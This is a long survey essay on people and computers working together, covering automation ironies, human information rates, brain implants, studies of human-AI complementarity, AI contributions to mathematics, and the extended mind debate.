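In one month a chemical plant has 10 real faults and 990 harmless disturbances. The alarm sounds for 8 faults and 12 disturbances on its strict setting, and for all 10 faults and 190 disturbances on its sensitive setting. The operator is always right about an alarm she investigates, but she has time to investigate only 50 a month and can't tell in advance which ones signal real faults.

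The more sensitive alarm setting makes the plant less safe, but testing the alarm and the operator separately would not reveal this. On the strict setting there are 20 alarms, so the operator investigates them all and finds 8 faults. On the sensitive setting there are 200, so she investigates only a quarter of them and finds 2 or 3 faults on average. An engineer who tested the alarm alone might well choose the sensitive setting because it misses nothing, and a psychologist who tested the operator alone would find that she makes no mistakes.

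Woods reported that performance in such cases depends mainly on how readily the alarm sounds, how busy the operator is and how she divides her attention. He concluded that designers should treat the alarm as evidence for the operator to weigh rather than an answer to accept or reject. If the plant's alarm also showed how far the pressure had risen, she could start with the 50 worst readings and would probably find most of the faults.

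He applied the same reasoning to the "expert systems" of the 1980s, programs that recommended a diagnosis or a decision. In a typical design, the user typed in data when prompted, and the machine gave its solution. The user was in effect the interface between the machine and the world. Users kept responsibility for the outcome and could in principle overrule the machine, but they had little basis for doing so. Woods thought some users would end up always rejecting the machine's solutions, while others would never dare to override them. The adjusters in the invented claims office, who sign figures they may not be able to judge, could easily do either.

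Woods defined a cognitive system as goal directed and counted a human and machine together as one such system. Taken literally, this means every joint cognitive system has goals by definition. But he also wanted the human problem solver to be in charge, with the machine as a member of staff, so the goals in his examples seem to be that person's. Both the alarm case and the airliner's cockpit can be explained without any other goals.

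### Bainbridge on the tasks left over

In *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. These form "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and the designers may have given little thought to helping the operator with them. The operator also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

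Taking over from an automatic system is difficult for two reasons that reinforce each other. Skills decline without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. She may overcorrect in one direction and then the other, making the process oscillate. The system is also most likely to hand over control when something unusual has happened, which takes more skill to handle than normal running. If an operator used to deal with 200 disturbances a year and automation now handles all but the 5 hardest, she gets a fortieth of the practice, and none of it is on easy cases.

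This is Licklider's humanly extended machine again, but Bainbridge added that the arrangement gets worse as the machine improves, because each easy task that engineers automate removes some of the practice that prepared the operator for the hard ones. Unlike Wiener's operator, who lacked information, hers may have it but no longer know what to do with it. Automation could still make a plant safer overall, since 195 disturbances now need no human action. Whether that outweighs the harder cases depends on how often the automatic system fails and how bad its failures are.

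*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that designers often treat the variability of human behaviour as a defect to control, although few of their solutions would work if people didn't keep adapting. If so, a plant may depend on its operators as much as they depend on it. This dependence could give the operators some bargaining power, but only if managers know about it.

### One office, two communities

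The US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) started a military command and control programme in June 1961, with an initial budget of $5.8 million. It did so partly because the Air Force had a spare large computer, bought as a backup for SAGE. Licklider took over in October 1962 and, by his own later account, ran it as a programme in interactive computing. He moved much of the work to universities, and the programme became ARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office.

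The office paid for both kinds of research. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology it funded Project MAC, which included a large time-sharing system and Marvin Minsky's artificial intelligence (AI) group. In California it supported John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", and Engelbart's laboratory at SRI. AI researchers also worked near Engelbart at SRI, and *Douglas Carl Engelbart* describes AI as a very hot topic there.

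Two communities gradually formed. AI researchers held their first international conference in 1969, and those who studied how people work with computers had a regular conference from the early 1980s. Later histories often describe the two as rivals, one trying to replace people and the other to augment them.

The early record doesn't fit this description well. Ashby's paper on amplifying intelligence first appeared in *Automata Studies*, which McCarthy edited with Claude Shannon, according to the bibliography in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*. McCarthy was also among the first to argue for time-sharing, and in 1963 he and Licklider co-wrote a paper on the small system at Bolt, Beranek and Newman. Engelbart wrote that the development of "artificial intelligence" had in a sense been going on for centuries, since every new tool or method added to what people could do. Twenty years later Allen Newell,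 one of the founders of AI, co-wrote *The Psychology of Human-Computer Interaction*. But these were all prominent people, who tend to move between fields more easily than their students do.

The two communities differed over what counted as success. Writing in *AI Magazine* for the builders of expert systems, Woods complained that they judged a machine by whether its own answers were usually correct, then treated users who ignored those answers as a separate problem. One proposal to win doctors over was to let them enter facts they considered important, even if the program didn't use those facts. Woods wanted to judge the human and the machine by what they achieved together.

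## What people and computers achieve together today

Licklider's case for symbiosis assumed that people and computers could be closely coupled and that each would be good at what the other did badly. He could not test either assumption in 1960. Since then, researchers have measured how fast people pass information to machines and have run more than a hundred experiments comparing a person and a machine working together with each working alone.

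### How fast people type, speak and act

Engineers measure a channel's capacity in bits per second, using the same bits in which Ashby measured selection. A rate of 10 bits per second therefore means picking one of 1,024 equally likely options every second. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) reviewed almost a century of measurements and concluded that people manage roughly 10 bits per second at almost any task.

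Typing illustrates how a person's output can be measured in bits per second. An expert types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, but English is so predictable that each new character carries only about 1 bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. The calculation ignores how hard the typist hits the keys, because that doesn't affect the text. Typists slow down sharply when they copy random characters, so their fingers are probably not what limits their speed on ordinary text.

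The table gives more of their estimates. The last row, from The New York Times (2024), is the download rate of a typical American home.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Listening to English narration | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
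| Speaking, average of 17 languages | 39 |
| Home internet connection | 262 million |

The figures vary partly because researchers count information differently. The figure for listening assumes 1 bit per character, as the figure for typing does. The figure for speaking comes from *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé and colleagues, 2019), which considered only how well each syllable predicts the next, so it counted as information some of what a listener could have guessed from the rest of the conversation. "About 10" is best read as "between 5 and 50", which is still millions of times slower than the home connection.

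The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepts the estimate for conscious tasks but notes, in Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), that unconscious processes such as walking might have much higher rates. This matters much more for controlling an artificial leg than for telling a computer what to do.

People and computers can be closely coupled through a slow channel because a few bits can change a great deal, as in Ashby's example of the plumber and the telephone directory. Suppose a programmer types a 50-word instruction to an AI system, which takes 25 seconds and conveys about 250 bits. The system writes 1,000 lines of code with 40 characters each. If code is about as predictable as English, that is 40,000 bits, of which the programmer specified very few. Reading the code at 28 to 45 bits per second would take her between 15 and 24 minutes.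 The coupling is close but lopsided, because she needs far longer to check the work than to request it.

Licklider's commander had to wait until the following week for a computer's answer. Computers have since removed that delay, and people now cause much of the waiting that remains.

### Brain implants in late 2026

A brain-computer interface records brain activity and turns it into text or commands. The implants in the trials described here are for people with severe paralysis, who try to speak or move while software infers what they intended.

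*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes the longest test at home. The participant, a 45-year-old man, is paralysed and his speech is very hard to understand because he has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. Every 80 milliseconds, software estimates which speech sound he is attempting, and a language model then picks the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000.

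Over nearly two years he used the system for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present, while keeping a full-time job. He produced about 183,000 sentences, averaging 56 words per minute. When he repeated sentences from a screen, the newest decoder got 99% of the words right. Everyday conversation was harder. By his own strict ratings, 53% of sentences came out exactly right, he corrected another 13%, and 26% were mostly correct.

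By the method Zheng and Meister use for typing, 56 words a minute is 4.7 bits per second. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* reports that two earlier speech implants reached 62 and 78 words a minute, compared with 36 for typing on a smartphone and 160 for natural conversation. These users therefore communicate faster than most people text, but much more slowly than people talk.

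Moving a cursor gives lower figures. The same man chose squares on a grid at 2.9 bits per second. With 36 squares, that would mean one correct choice every 1.8 seconds, each worth about 5 bits. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, reports faster cursor control. One of its 21 participants exceeded 10 bits per second within his first week, compared with 8 to 10 for able-bodied people using a mouse, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), which relays the company's figures.

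By November 2026 Neuralink had more than 30 participants. That month the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let the company start a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). The implant is still investigational (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*), and the company has not announced how many people will take part in the trial or for how long.

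A competitor, Paradromics, is at an earlier stage. Surgeons at the University of Michigan placed its first long-term implant in June 2026. The recipient, a woman with motor neuron disease, now sends text messages and speaks in a synthesized voice, and Paradromics reports that she has talked to her grandchildren by phone. In October the FDA allowed the company to recruit nationwide for its feasibility study.

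### Would a wider channel help?

An implant clearly helps these patients because it bypasses the damaged nerves that limit them. Musk hoped for a more general benefit, saying in 2018 that fingers were too slow and that Neuralink's long-term purpose was to make people "symbiotic with AI". Zheng and Meister call this the Musk illusion. They predict that even with an implant, his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so he might as well use a telephone.

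Zheng and Meister's best evidence comes from people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. In one record attempt of 12.78 seconds, the solver looked at the cube for about 5.5 seconds, taking in about 12 bits per second, and spent the rest turning it. If the hands were the bottleneck, looking should have been far quicker than turning. The solver had to memorise what he saw, which may have slowed him down. Zheng and Meister reply that people who memorise a pack of cards take it in at a similar rate, even though they must remember it for five minutes.

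Jiang (2026) argues in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that adding electrodes to a brain implant would help less and less. At first, extra electrodes make the decoding more accurate, so the user has fewer errors to correct. But they also pick up words that she is only reading, or has considered and rejected. Sending all of these would misrepresent what she wants to say, so she has to choose and confirm her message. This takes more work as the implant reads more. Prediction can save some of this work, but it may produce words she didn't intend.

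Practice can also improve performance. A paralysed man known as T18 learned to type by attempting finger movements on an imaginary keyboard. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* reports that his speed rose from 30 or 40 characters per minute to 110. The researchers kept the decoder's design fixed and its accuracy stayed about the same, so most of the improvement seems to have come from him. His final speed was still only about 1.8 bits per second.

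Matt Angle of Paradromics accepts that people act at 10 to 50 bits per second but thinks brain implants need far higher data rates. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he compares an implant to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read a number plate even though the plate holds only a few characters. He also argues that people want to see and move for themselves, not just have a machine describe the view and fetch a beer. His company sells or hopes to sell such implants, but both points seem right. Neither implies that a healthy person could give a computer instructions much faster than by talking.

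The question isn't entirely closed because, as Jiang notes, nobody has measured whether people have a faster stream of plans that never reaches their behaviour. Future implants could provide a test. If someone used one to make deliberate, correct choices at 100 bits per second, Zheng and Meister would be wrong. In 2017, Stanford's participants moved cursors at between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second, and Musk later predicted improvements of "orders of magnitude", according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink's best users have since roughly caught up with a mouse. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports more than 200 bits per second, but that is the device's speed on the company's own benchmark and doesn't show that a person could express anything that fast.

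### When a pair beats its better member

Licklider's other premise was that people and computers have complementary strengths. A fair test is whether the pair outperforms its better member working alone. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, by Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), quotes a definition of hybrid intelligence that also requires "superior results than each of them could have done in separation". Many studies test only whether people do better with the machine than without it, which is an easier standard to meet.

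Suppose an adjuster in the invented claims office decides whether 100 claims are covered. Working alone, she gets 80 right and the AI system gets 90 right. They agree on 78 claims, of which 74 are right and 4 are wrong. Of the 22 on which they disagree, she is right on 6 and the system is right on 16.

When they work together, she has to choose between her answer and the system's in those 22 cases. If she chooses correctly in 15 of them, the pair gets 74 + 15 = 89 right. The insurer can truthfully report that AI raised her score from 80 to 89, but the system alone would have scored 90. She must choose correctly in at least 17 of the 22 cases to beat the system. If she always chose correctly, the pair would score 96.

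Now suppose a better system gets 97 claims right while the adjuster still gets 80. They disagree on 19 claims, and she is right about only one of them. The pair can now beat the system only if she chooses the correct answer all 19 times. That would raise the total to 98, and a single wrong choice would bring it back to 97.

The arithmetic leaves out some reasons to keep her. She might notice when two answers agree but are both wrong, or know something about a customer that the system was never given. The insurer may also want a person to be accountable for the decision. An accuracy test won't measure any of this unless it includes such cases.

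### What the experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone but 0.23 below whichever of the two did better alone. On a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, those differences would be 6.4 and 2.3 points.

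The average combines gains on some tasks with losses on others. When people were better than the AI, the combination performed 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person made performance 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. The likely explanation is that people who know a task better than the machine are also better at telling when to trust it. This bodes badly for complementarity, because AI will outperform people at more tasks as it improves.

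The kind of task also seemed to matter. Combinations lost 0.27 on decision tasks and gained 0.19 on creative tasks, such as producing a text or a picture. The gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) describes the pattern as losses in decisions and gains in content creation, which slightly overstates the evidence for the gains.

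Those experiments are dated, because most used AI systems much weaker than today's. Some from 2025 tested language models, but those models are already old too. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025), 92 doctors read written cases and said how they would manage the patients. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors with their usual resources, but GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it.

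Members of the public did much worse. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) asked 1,298 people in Britain what might be wrong in an invented medical scenario. When the researchers gave the full scenario to the language models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time, which was no better than people without them. Users often left out important details, and when a model suggested the right condition among wrong ones, they didn't always pick it. This looks more like a failure of coupling between person and model than a lack of complementary strengths.

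Medical diagnosis offers at least one good example of complementarity. Zöller and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, had five language models diagnose more than 2,000 written cases that doctors had already diagnosed. Statistically combining the two sets of answers gave better diagnoses than doctors or models alone, mainly because the doctors and the models made different mistakes. The doctors answered without seeing the models' answers, which probably helped. Hemmatian and colleagues describe research in which people who could see one another's estimates converged and became less accurate as a group. If so, people and machines may sometimes do best together when they are not closely coupled, whereas Licklider wanted both close coupling and the best joint performance.

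Workplace studies usually can't show whether people with AI do better than AI alone, because they have no AI-only group. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 Procter & Gamble employees develop product ideas. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it, but the study didn't measure how good the AI's ideas would have been by themselves.

The same is true of the Swedish breast cancer screening trial that Gommers and colleagues (January 2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support, in which the system sorted the images by risk and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers at screening with AI and 73.8% without it, with no more false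 alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference could be due to chance. Interim results had also shown 44% less reading work for radiologists.

This is very good evidence that AI-supported screening is better than reading by two radiologists. But the trial compared AI-supported reading with human reading, not with AI alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. There were good ethical reasons not to have a third group of women whose scans were read only by AI. Such reasons may make the strict test of complementarity hardest to run in the cases where people most want the result.

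### Is the interim ending?

Licklider expected an interim period in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. That period has ended in chess and appears to be ending in parts of mathematics and programming. It is hard to say the same of medicine, or of work where someone still has to decide what is worth doing.

In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Garry Kasparov (2010) recalls a 1998 match against Veselin Topalov in which each player could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005, an online tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won against a field that included grandmasters with computers, and Kasparov credited their skill in directing the machines. At that time, a person with a computer could still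 beat the strongest computer.

Chess programs have since improved so much that human help now adds little. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs and have days to think, nearly every game at the top level is now a draw. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, so the period when programs were better than people but worse than a person and a program working together seems to have lasted only 10 or 15 years.

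In mathematics, an AI model has now formed a hypothesis, a job that Licklider's table reserved for people. The problem called 3-SAT asks whether a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, can all hold at once. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps for n variables, or about 10³⁰ steps for 100 variables. Most researchers believed that no method could avoid exponential growth. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) presents one that does. An internal Claude model had found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI's AI had refuted the same belief, with a proof that a computer checked line by line. People had posed the problem decades earlier, but AI formed the hypothesis.

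The laboratory of mathematicians and computers is still useful so far, although Ivan Sutherland had said that a machine like this would make it useless. Lance Fortnow (October 2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. People working with AI have also strengthened an AI result about the equations of fluid flow. In September, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to prove that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid to infinite speed. Ten weeks later, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that this can happen with no outside force, as Terence Tao (November 2026) describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*.

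The proof still doesn't establish complementarity, because nobody knows whether the same AI would have found it without the two mathematicians. It is also unclear how independent OpenAI's agents were. Buckmaster says the company took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. Such disputes may continue as long as mathematicians and AI systems work on the same problems, because a single discovery has no control group.

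METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found that AI models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. The best public models complete about half of tasks that take such people up to 27 hours. These tasks have clear goals, and many have answers that a computer can check. On such tasks, a programmer who steps in may soon be in the same position as the adjuster with the 97% system.

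Programmers do a lot of work besides writing code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers whose employer had ordered them to double their output with AI. They doubled the number of changes they proposed, and the share that later had to be undone did not rise. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, each release takes more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra code may be improving the products in ways that the number of releases doesn't measure, but much of it is probably waiting for someone to review it or decide whether anyone needs it.

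## When a computer becomes part of a person's mind

A programmer and an AI system may write better software together than either could alone, even if the system is no more part of her mind than a good colleague is. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that something outside the body can be part of its user's mind, and tried to explain when. A note on the paper lists them "in order of degree of belief in the central thesis", with Clark first.

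### Otto's notebook

The philosopher Brie Gertler divides the argument of the paper "The Extended Mind" into a claim about mental processing and a more contentious claim about beliefs. The paper supports the first claim with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Imagining a shape turned by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while turning it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit.

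Clark and Chalmers also considered a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. They thought the implant's work would clearly be part of the player's thinking, and they saw no relevant difference between the implant and the button. The button is outside the skull, but the dispute is about whether that matters. Their general rule, which philosophers call the parity principle, is that if we would count a process as thinking when it happened in the head, we should also count it when it happens outside.

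For beliefs, they invented two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street too. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, since people believe many things they aren't currently thinking about.
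2. Her stored information counted as a belief because of what it did. It was available when she needed it and, together with her wish to see the exhibition, it explains where she walked.
3. The address in the notebook does the same for Otto.
4. Being inside or outside the skin is not in itself a reason to treat the two cases differently.
5. So Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, and his belief was partly in the notebook.

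Clark and Chalmers also imagined a twin who is physically identical to Otto but whose notebook wrongly puts the museum on 51st Street. The twin walks to 51st Street, and since his body is the same as Otto's, the difference in where they go must come from their notebooks.

A critic could say that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers replied that this adds a needless step to every explanation of what Otto does, since we don't explain Inga's walk by citing her beliefs about her memory. But the extra step is sometimes useful. If Otto leaves the notebook in a taxi, his belief that the address is in it explains why he phones the taxi company.

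The slow connection between people and computers doesn't count against the argument that a computer can be part of a person's mind. Clark and Chalmers imagined a woman whose brain has a poor connection to her own memory, and thought she would still believe what she could retrieve. If so, a faster connection, such as a brain implant, would not by itself make a computer more a part of someone's mind, and a phone might already be part of it.

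The argument depends most on the claim that a belief is whatever plays the right part in guiding action. Someone who thinks belief requires more can reject the conclusion. Clark and Chalmers accepted that people might not ordinarily say Otto has the belief, but argued that the word "belief" would be more useful if they did. Their conclusion is therefore partly a proposal about how to use a word, and no experiment on Otto could refute it. They limited it to states such as beliefs, and allowed that experiences might depend only on what happens inside the body.

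### A search engine and an assistant with a memory

Otto's notebook differs from a guidebook he consults once. Clark and Chalmers listed four features that make it a good candidate for part of his mind. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant (constancy). He can get the information easily (easy access). He accepts what he reads there automatically (automatic endorsement). He consciously accepted the information earlier, which is why it is in the notebook (past endorsement). They were unsure whether past endorsement was necessary, because people may acquire some beliefs without noticing.

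Suppose a woman often uses a search engine and has an AI assistant that keeps notes about her between conversations, as Licklider and Taylor's OLIVER would have done.

| Condition | Search engine | Assistant that remembers her |
|---|---|---|
| Constancy | Partly, since she often acts without searching | Yes if she uses it for most things |
| Easy access | Partly, since she must choose search words and read the results | Mostly, since she can ask in ordinary words |
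| Automatic endorsement | Usually not, since she sees several sources and compares them | Often, since she gets a single answer |
| Past endorsement | No, since other people wrote the pages | Yes for what she told it to save, but not for its guesses about her or its new answers |

Clark and Chalmers expected the Internet to fail several of their conditions, except perhaps for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. That description fits far more people now than in 1998. According to New Scientist, Clark still worries about constancy, because power cuts and cyberattacks could make online services unavailable.

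AI assistants differ from search engines most on the condition of automatic endorsement. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, point out that search engines show competing sources and leave the user to compare them. An AI assistant finds, weighs and summarises the sources itself, and they fear that its users will stop checking. The condition is awkward because it is sensible to check everything an assistant says, but by this condition the assistant is then less a part of the user's mind than if the user believed whatever it said.

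Past endorsement matters because other people may be able to change what the machine stores. In a 2019 study at the University of Waterloo, which New Scientist describes, volunteers typed out a list of words to help them remember it. When the researchers added a word, the volunteers were highly confident that it had been on the original list. Clark and Chalmers left open whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had put in his notebook. If past endorsement isn't necessary for belief, he would believe it. By the same reasoning, a company that altered its assistant's notes could give users new beliefs before they had read the notes.

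### Coupled to a mind, or part of one?

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa object that being coupled to something is different from being part of it. For instance, the nerves that make a muscle contract are coupled to the muscle but aren't part of it. Adams and Aizawa joke that by Clark's reasoning, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician.

Clark replies in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006) that much of the dispute comes from "crossed wires". In the version printed after Adams and Aizawa's chapter, he compares the pencil to a single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex. The neuron doesn't think it sees a spiral, but it can still be part of a monkey that does. Clark says he and Chalmers were asking when an object belongs to a thinking system, not whether it thinks by itself. They also never claimed that any coupling would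 be enough, which is why they gave conditions. This seems to answer the joke about the pencil. It also explains why the treadmill that follows a runner's pulse isn't part of her mind, however tightly the two are coupled.

Adams and Aizawa also propose that a cognitive process must involve states that don't get their meaning from convention. The word "museum" in Otto's notebook means what it does because English speakers use it that way, but no such convention gives a pattern of activity in his brain its meaning. Clark answers by imagining Martians whose brains store pictures of written pages, which they can later recall and read. He thinks we would count these pictures as part of a Martian's memory, even though the words in them also get their meaning from convention, and his reply is a good one if we share that intuition.

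Adams and Aizawa's other argument is that brains process information differently from tools. As evidence, they noted that brains can handle language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars, while phones, personal computers and other devices could not. Machines now do all three, so these abilities are no longer evidence of a difference. The argument might still hold if machines do these things in a very different way from brains.

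Even if an AI assistant thinks in the way Adams and Aizawa require, it may be a second mind that its user talks to rather than part of her own. Clark similarly says that some kind of coupling must determine which system a suitable part belongs to. The only mind Otto's notebook could belong to is Otto's, but an assistant could be part of its user's mind, a system of its own, or part of something larger.

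### How far a mind could spread

If a notebook can be part of someone's mind, one worry is that libraries, spouses and the whole Internet can be too. Clark and Chalmers partly accepted this. They mentioned the basketball coach John Wooden, whose wife remembered people's names for him, and suggested that a waiter who knows a regular customer's favourite meals might hold some of the customer's beliefs. They expected "belief" to apply less clearly as more of the conditions failed, with no sharp boundary.

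This reply is less convincing when an assistant can answer almost anything. Suppose a user's assistant can give the population of any of 10,000 towns within a second, and she always asks it when she needs one of these figures and accepts the answer. All 10,000 figures then meet the conditions of constancy, easy access and automatic endorsement. If those conditions are enough for belief, she already believes all the figures, including the populations of towns she has never heard of, which is hard to accept.

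Requiring past endorsement would limit her beliefs to the few figures she has looked up and saved. The condition that Clark and Chalmers trusted least is therefore the main one keeping minds to a reasonable size. Applied strictly, it would also exclude some ordinary beliefs, since Inga must have picked up many facts without ever consciously accepting them.

### A crew with no one at its centre

In 1984 Edwin Hutchins began observing navigation aboard a US Navy ship, planning to study how individuals think at work. He recalls in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) that after his first period at sea he realised how much of the thinking the crew did as a group.

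Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe how the crew guided the ship, which Hutchins called the *Palau*, through San Diego harbour. A team of up to ten people worked out its position about every three minutes. On a signal, two sailors, one on each side of the ship, used sighting devices to read the directions of three chosen landmarks between them. They reported the numbers over an intercom to a recorder on the bridge, who wrote them in a log and repeated them aloud. A plotter then used a tool like a protractor to draw the three lines on a chart, and the ship was inside the small triangle where they crossed. Another sailor measured the depth of the water. The crew had little time to spare, since a ship moving at 10 knots covers half a nautical mile in three minutes.

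No one knew everything that was going on. The sailors at the sides only had to find a landmark and read a number at the right moment. Even the navigator, who understood the whole procedure, worked mainly from the charts and logs. Hutchins therefore treated the team and its instruments as the unit that did the thinking, with people as some of its "computational elements". He expected such groups to have abilities and weaknesses that nobody could predict from their members alone. In his computer simulations of groups, for instance, more communication did not always help.

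Hutchins (2013), in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, explains how distributed cognition differs from Clark and Chalmers's approach. Researchers who study the extended mind start with a person, or a person's brain, and examine how far the mind extends beyond it. Those who study distributed cognition do not assume that a system has a centre. They look at where information flows most densely, and may find one centre, several or none.

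Hutchins also says that any cognitive process can be described as distributed, including one inside a single brain. He regards distributed cognition as a perspective, which no experiment could prove or disprove. In this sense, a person can be part of a larger cognitive system without a computer. For example, people standing in a queue are part of one, because Hutchins considers the queue a way of remembering who arrived first.

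### Who absorbs whom

The extended mind thesis treats a tool as part of a person's mind, as with Otto's notebook, while distributed cognition treats the person as one component of a larger system. Both descriptions can be true of the same office worker, because the first is about her memory and the second is about the office's work. Being absorbed into a larger agent would require her to lose some of her independence to it, and neither description shows whether she has.

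Keller and Bazerman mention that crews of commercial ships and leisure yachts navigate in much the same way as the *Palau*'s. Someone helping to sail a friend's yacht can argue about where to go and get off at the next port, but a Navy sailor can do neither. Since the thinking is organised similarly on both vessels, the difference must come from something else, chiefly military law and discipline.

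Extending one's mind doesn't guarantee independence. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings might sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If Otto rented his notebook from a company, the notebook might be part of his mind and still give the company great power over him.

Clark has argued that human cognition is "organism centered even when it is not organism bound". *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes this view and challenges it with the idea of "human-extended machine cognition", in which the machine is at the centre and people extend it. This resembles the humanly extended machines that Licklider disliked. *GPT is all you need* proposes a general intelligence made of people and AI systems, with human minds as "irreplaceable components". Their irreplaceability is better read as a hope than a prediction, because people did not remain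 irreplaceable in chess.

Clark and Chalmers's conditions don't determine which side extends the other. In the invented claims office, the adjusters are always available to the AI system, it can easily get their signed figures, and the monthly retraining accepts those figures automatically. If the system takes Otto's place and the adjusters take the notebook's, at least three of the four conditions seem to hold. The system may have no mind for the adjusters to extend, but then the conditions work for Otto only because we already know that he has a mind and his notebook doesn't. We need some other way to tell which side is an agent before we can say which has become part of the other.

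### When the tool answers back, adapts and serves millions

Unlike Otto's notebook, an AI assistant can disagree with its user, can change without the user changing it, and has many users.

An assistant that responds to its user could still be part of the user's mind, since Clark and Chalmers allowed that a spouse's memory could be. But it becomes harder to tell whose thoughts are whose. *Extended Creativity* (Gaggioli, Bartolotta and colleagues, 2025) classifies creative work with AI by how independently the system operates and how far people see it as an agent. It reserves "symbiosis" for cases in which the boundary between the person's and the AI's contributions gradually disappears. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) introduces a new term for a similar blending when people write or draw with AI, and discusses the risks that their own creativity will decline and that they will feel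 alienated from the result. A writer may not notice whether her ideas or the AI's predominate, so how the partnership feels to her is weak evidence of whose ideas they are. It would be better to measure how far people's conclusions depart from the AI's suggestions, as Gutoreva and colleagues propose.

Gutoreva and colleagues also argue that an AI system that learns its user's preferences and habits of reasoning is no longer really separate from the user. They conclude that making AI safe means designing the pair so that each regulates the other, as well as constraining the AI from outside. People would keep responsibility for goals and values, much as in Licklider's design. Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested their framework and that it may not apply to AI agents that work alone for long periods.

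Their safeguards fit badly with the idea that the AI is part of the self. They want systems to show their sources, admit uncertainty and prompt people to verify important answers. A user who checked answers this way would no longer endorse them automatically, so the AI would become less a part of her mind under Clark and Chalmers's conditions. She would treat it more like a colleague whose work she checks, which may well be safer.

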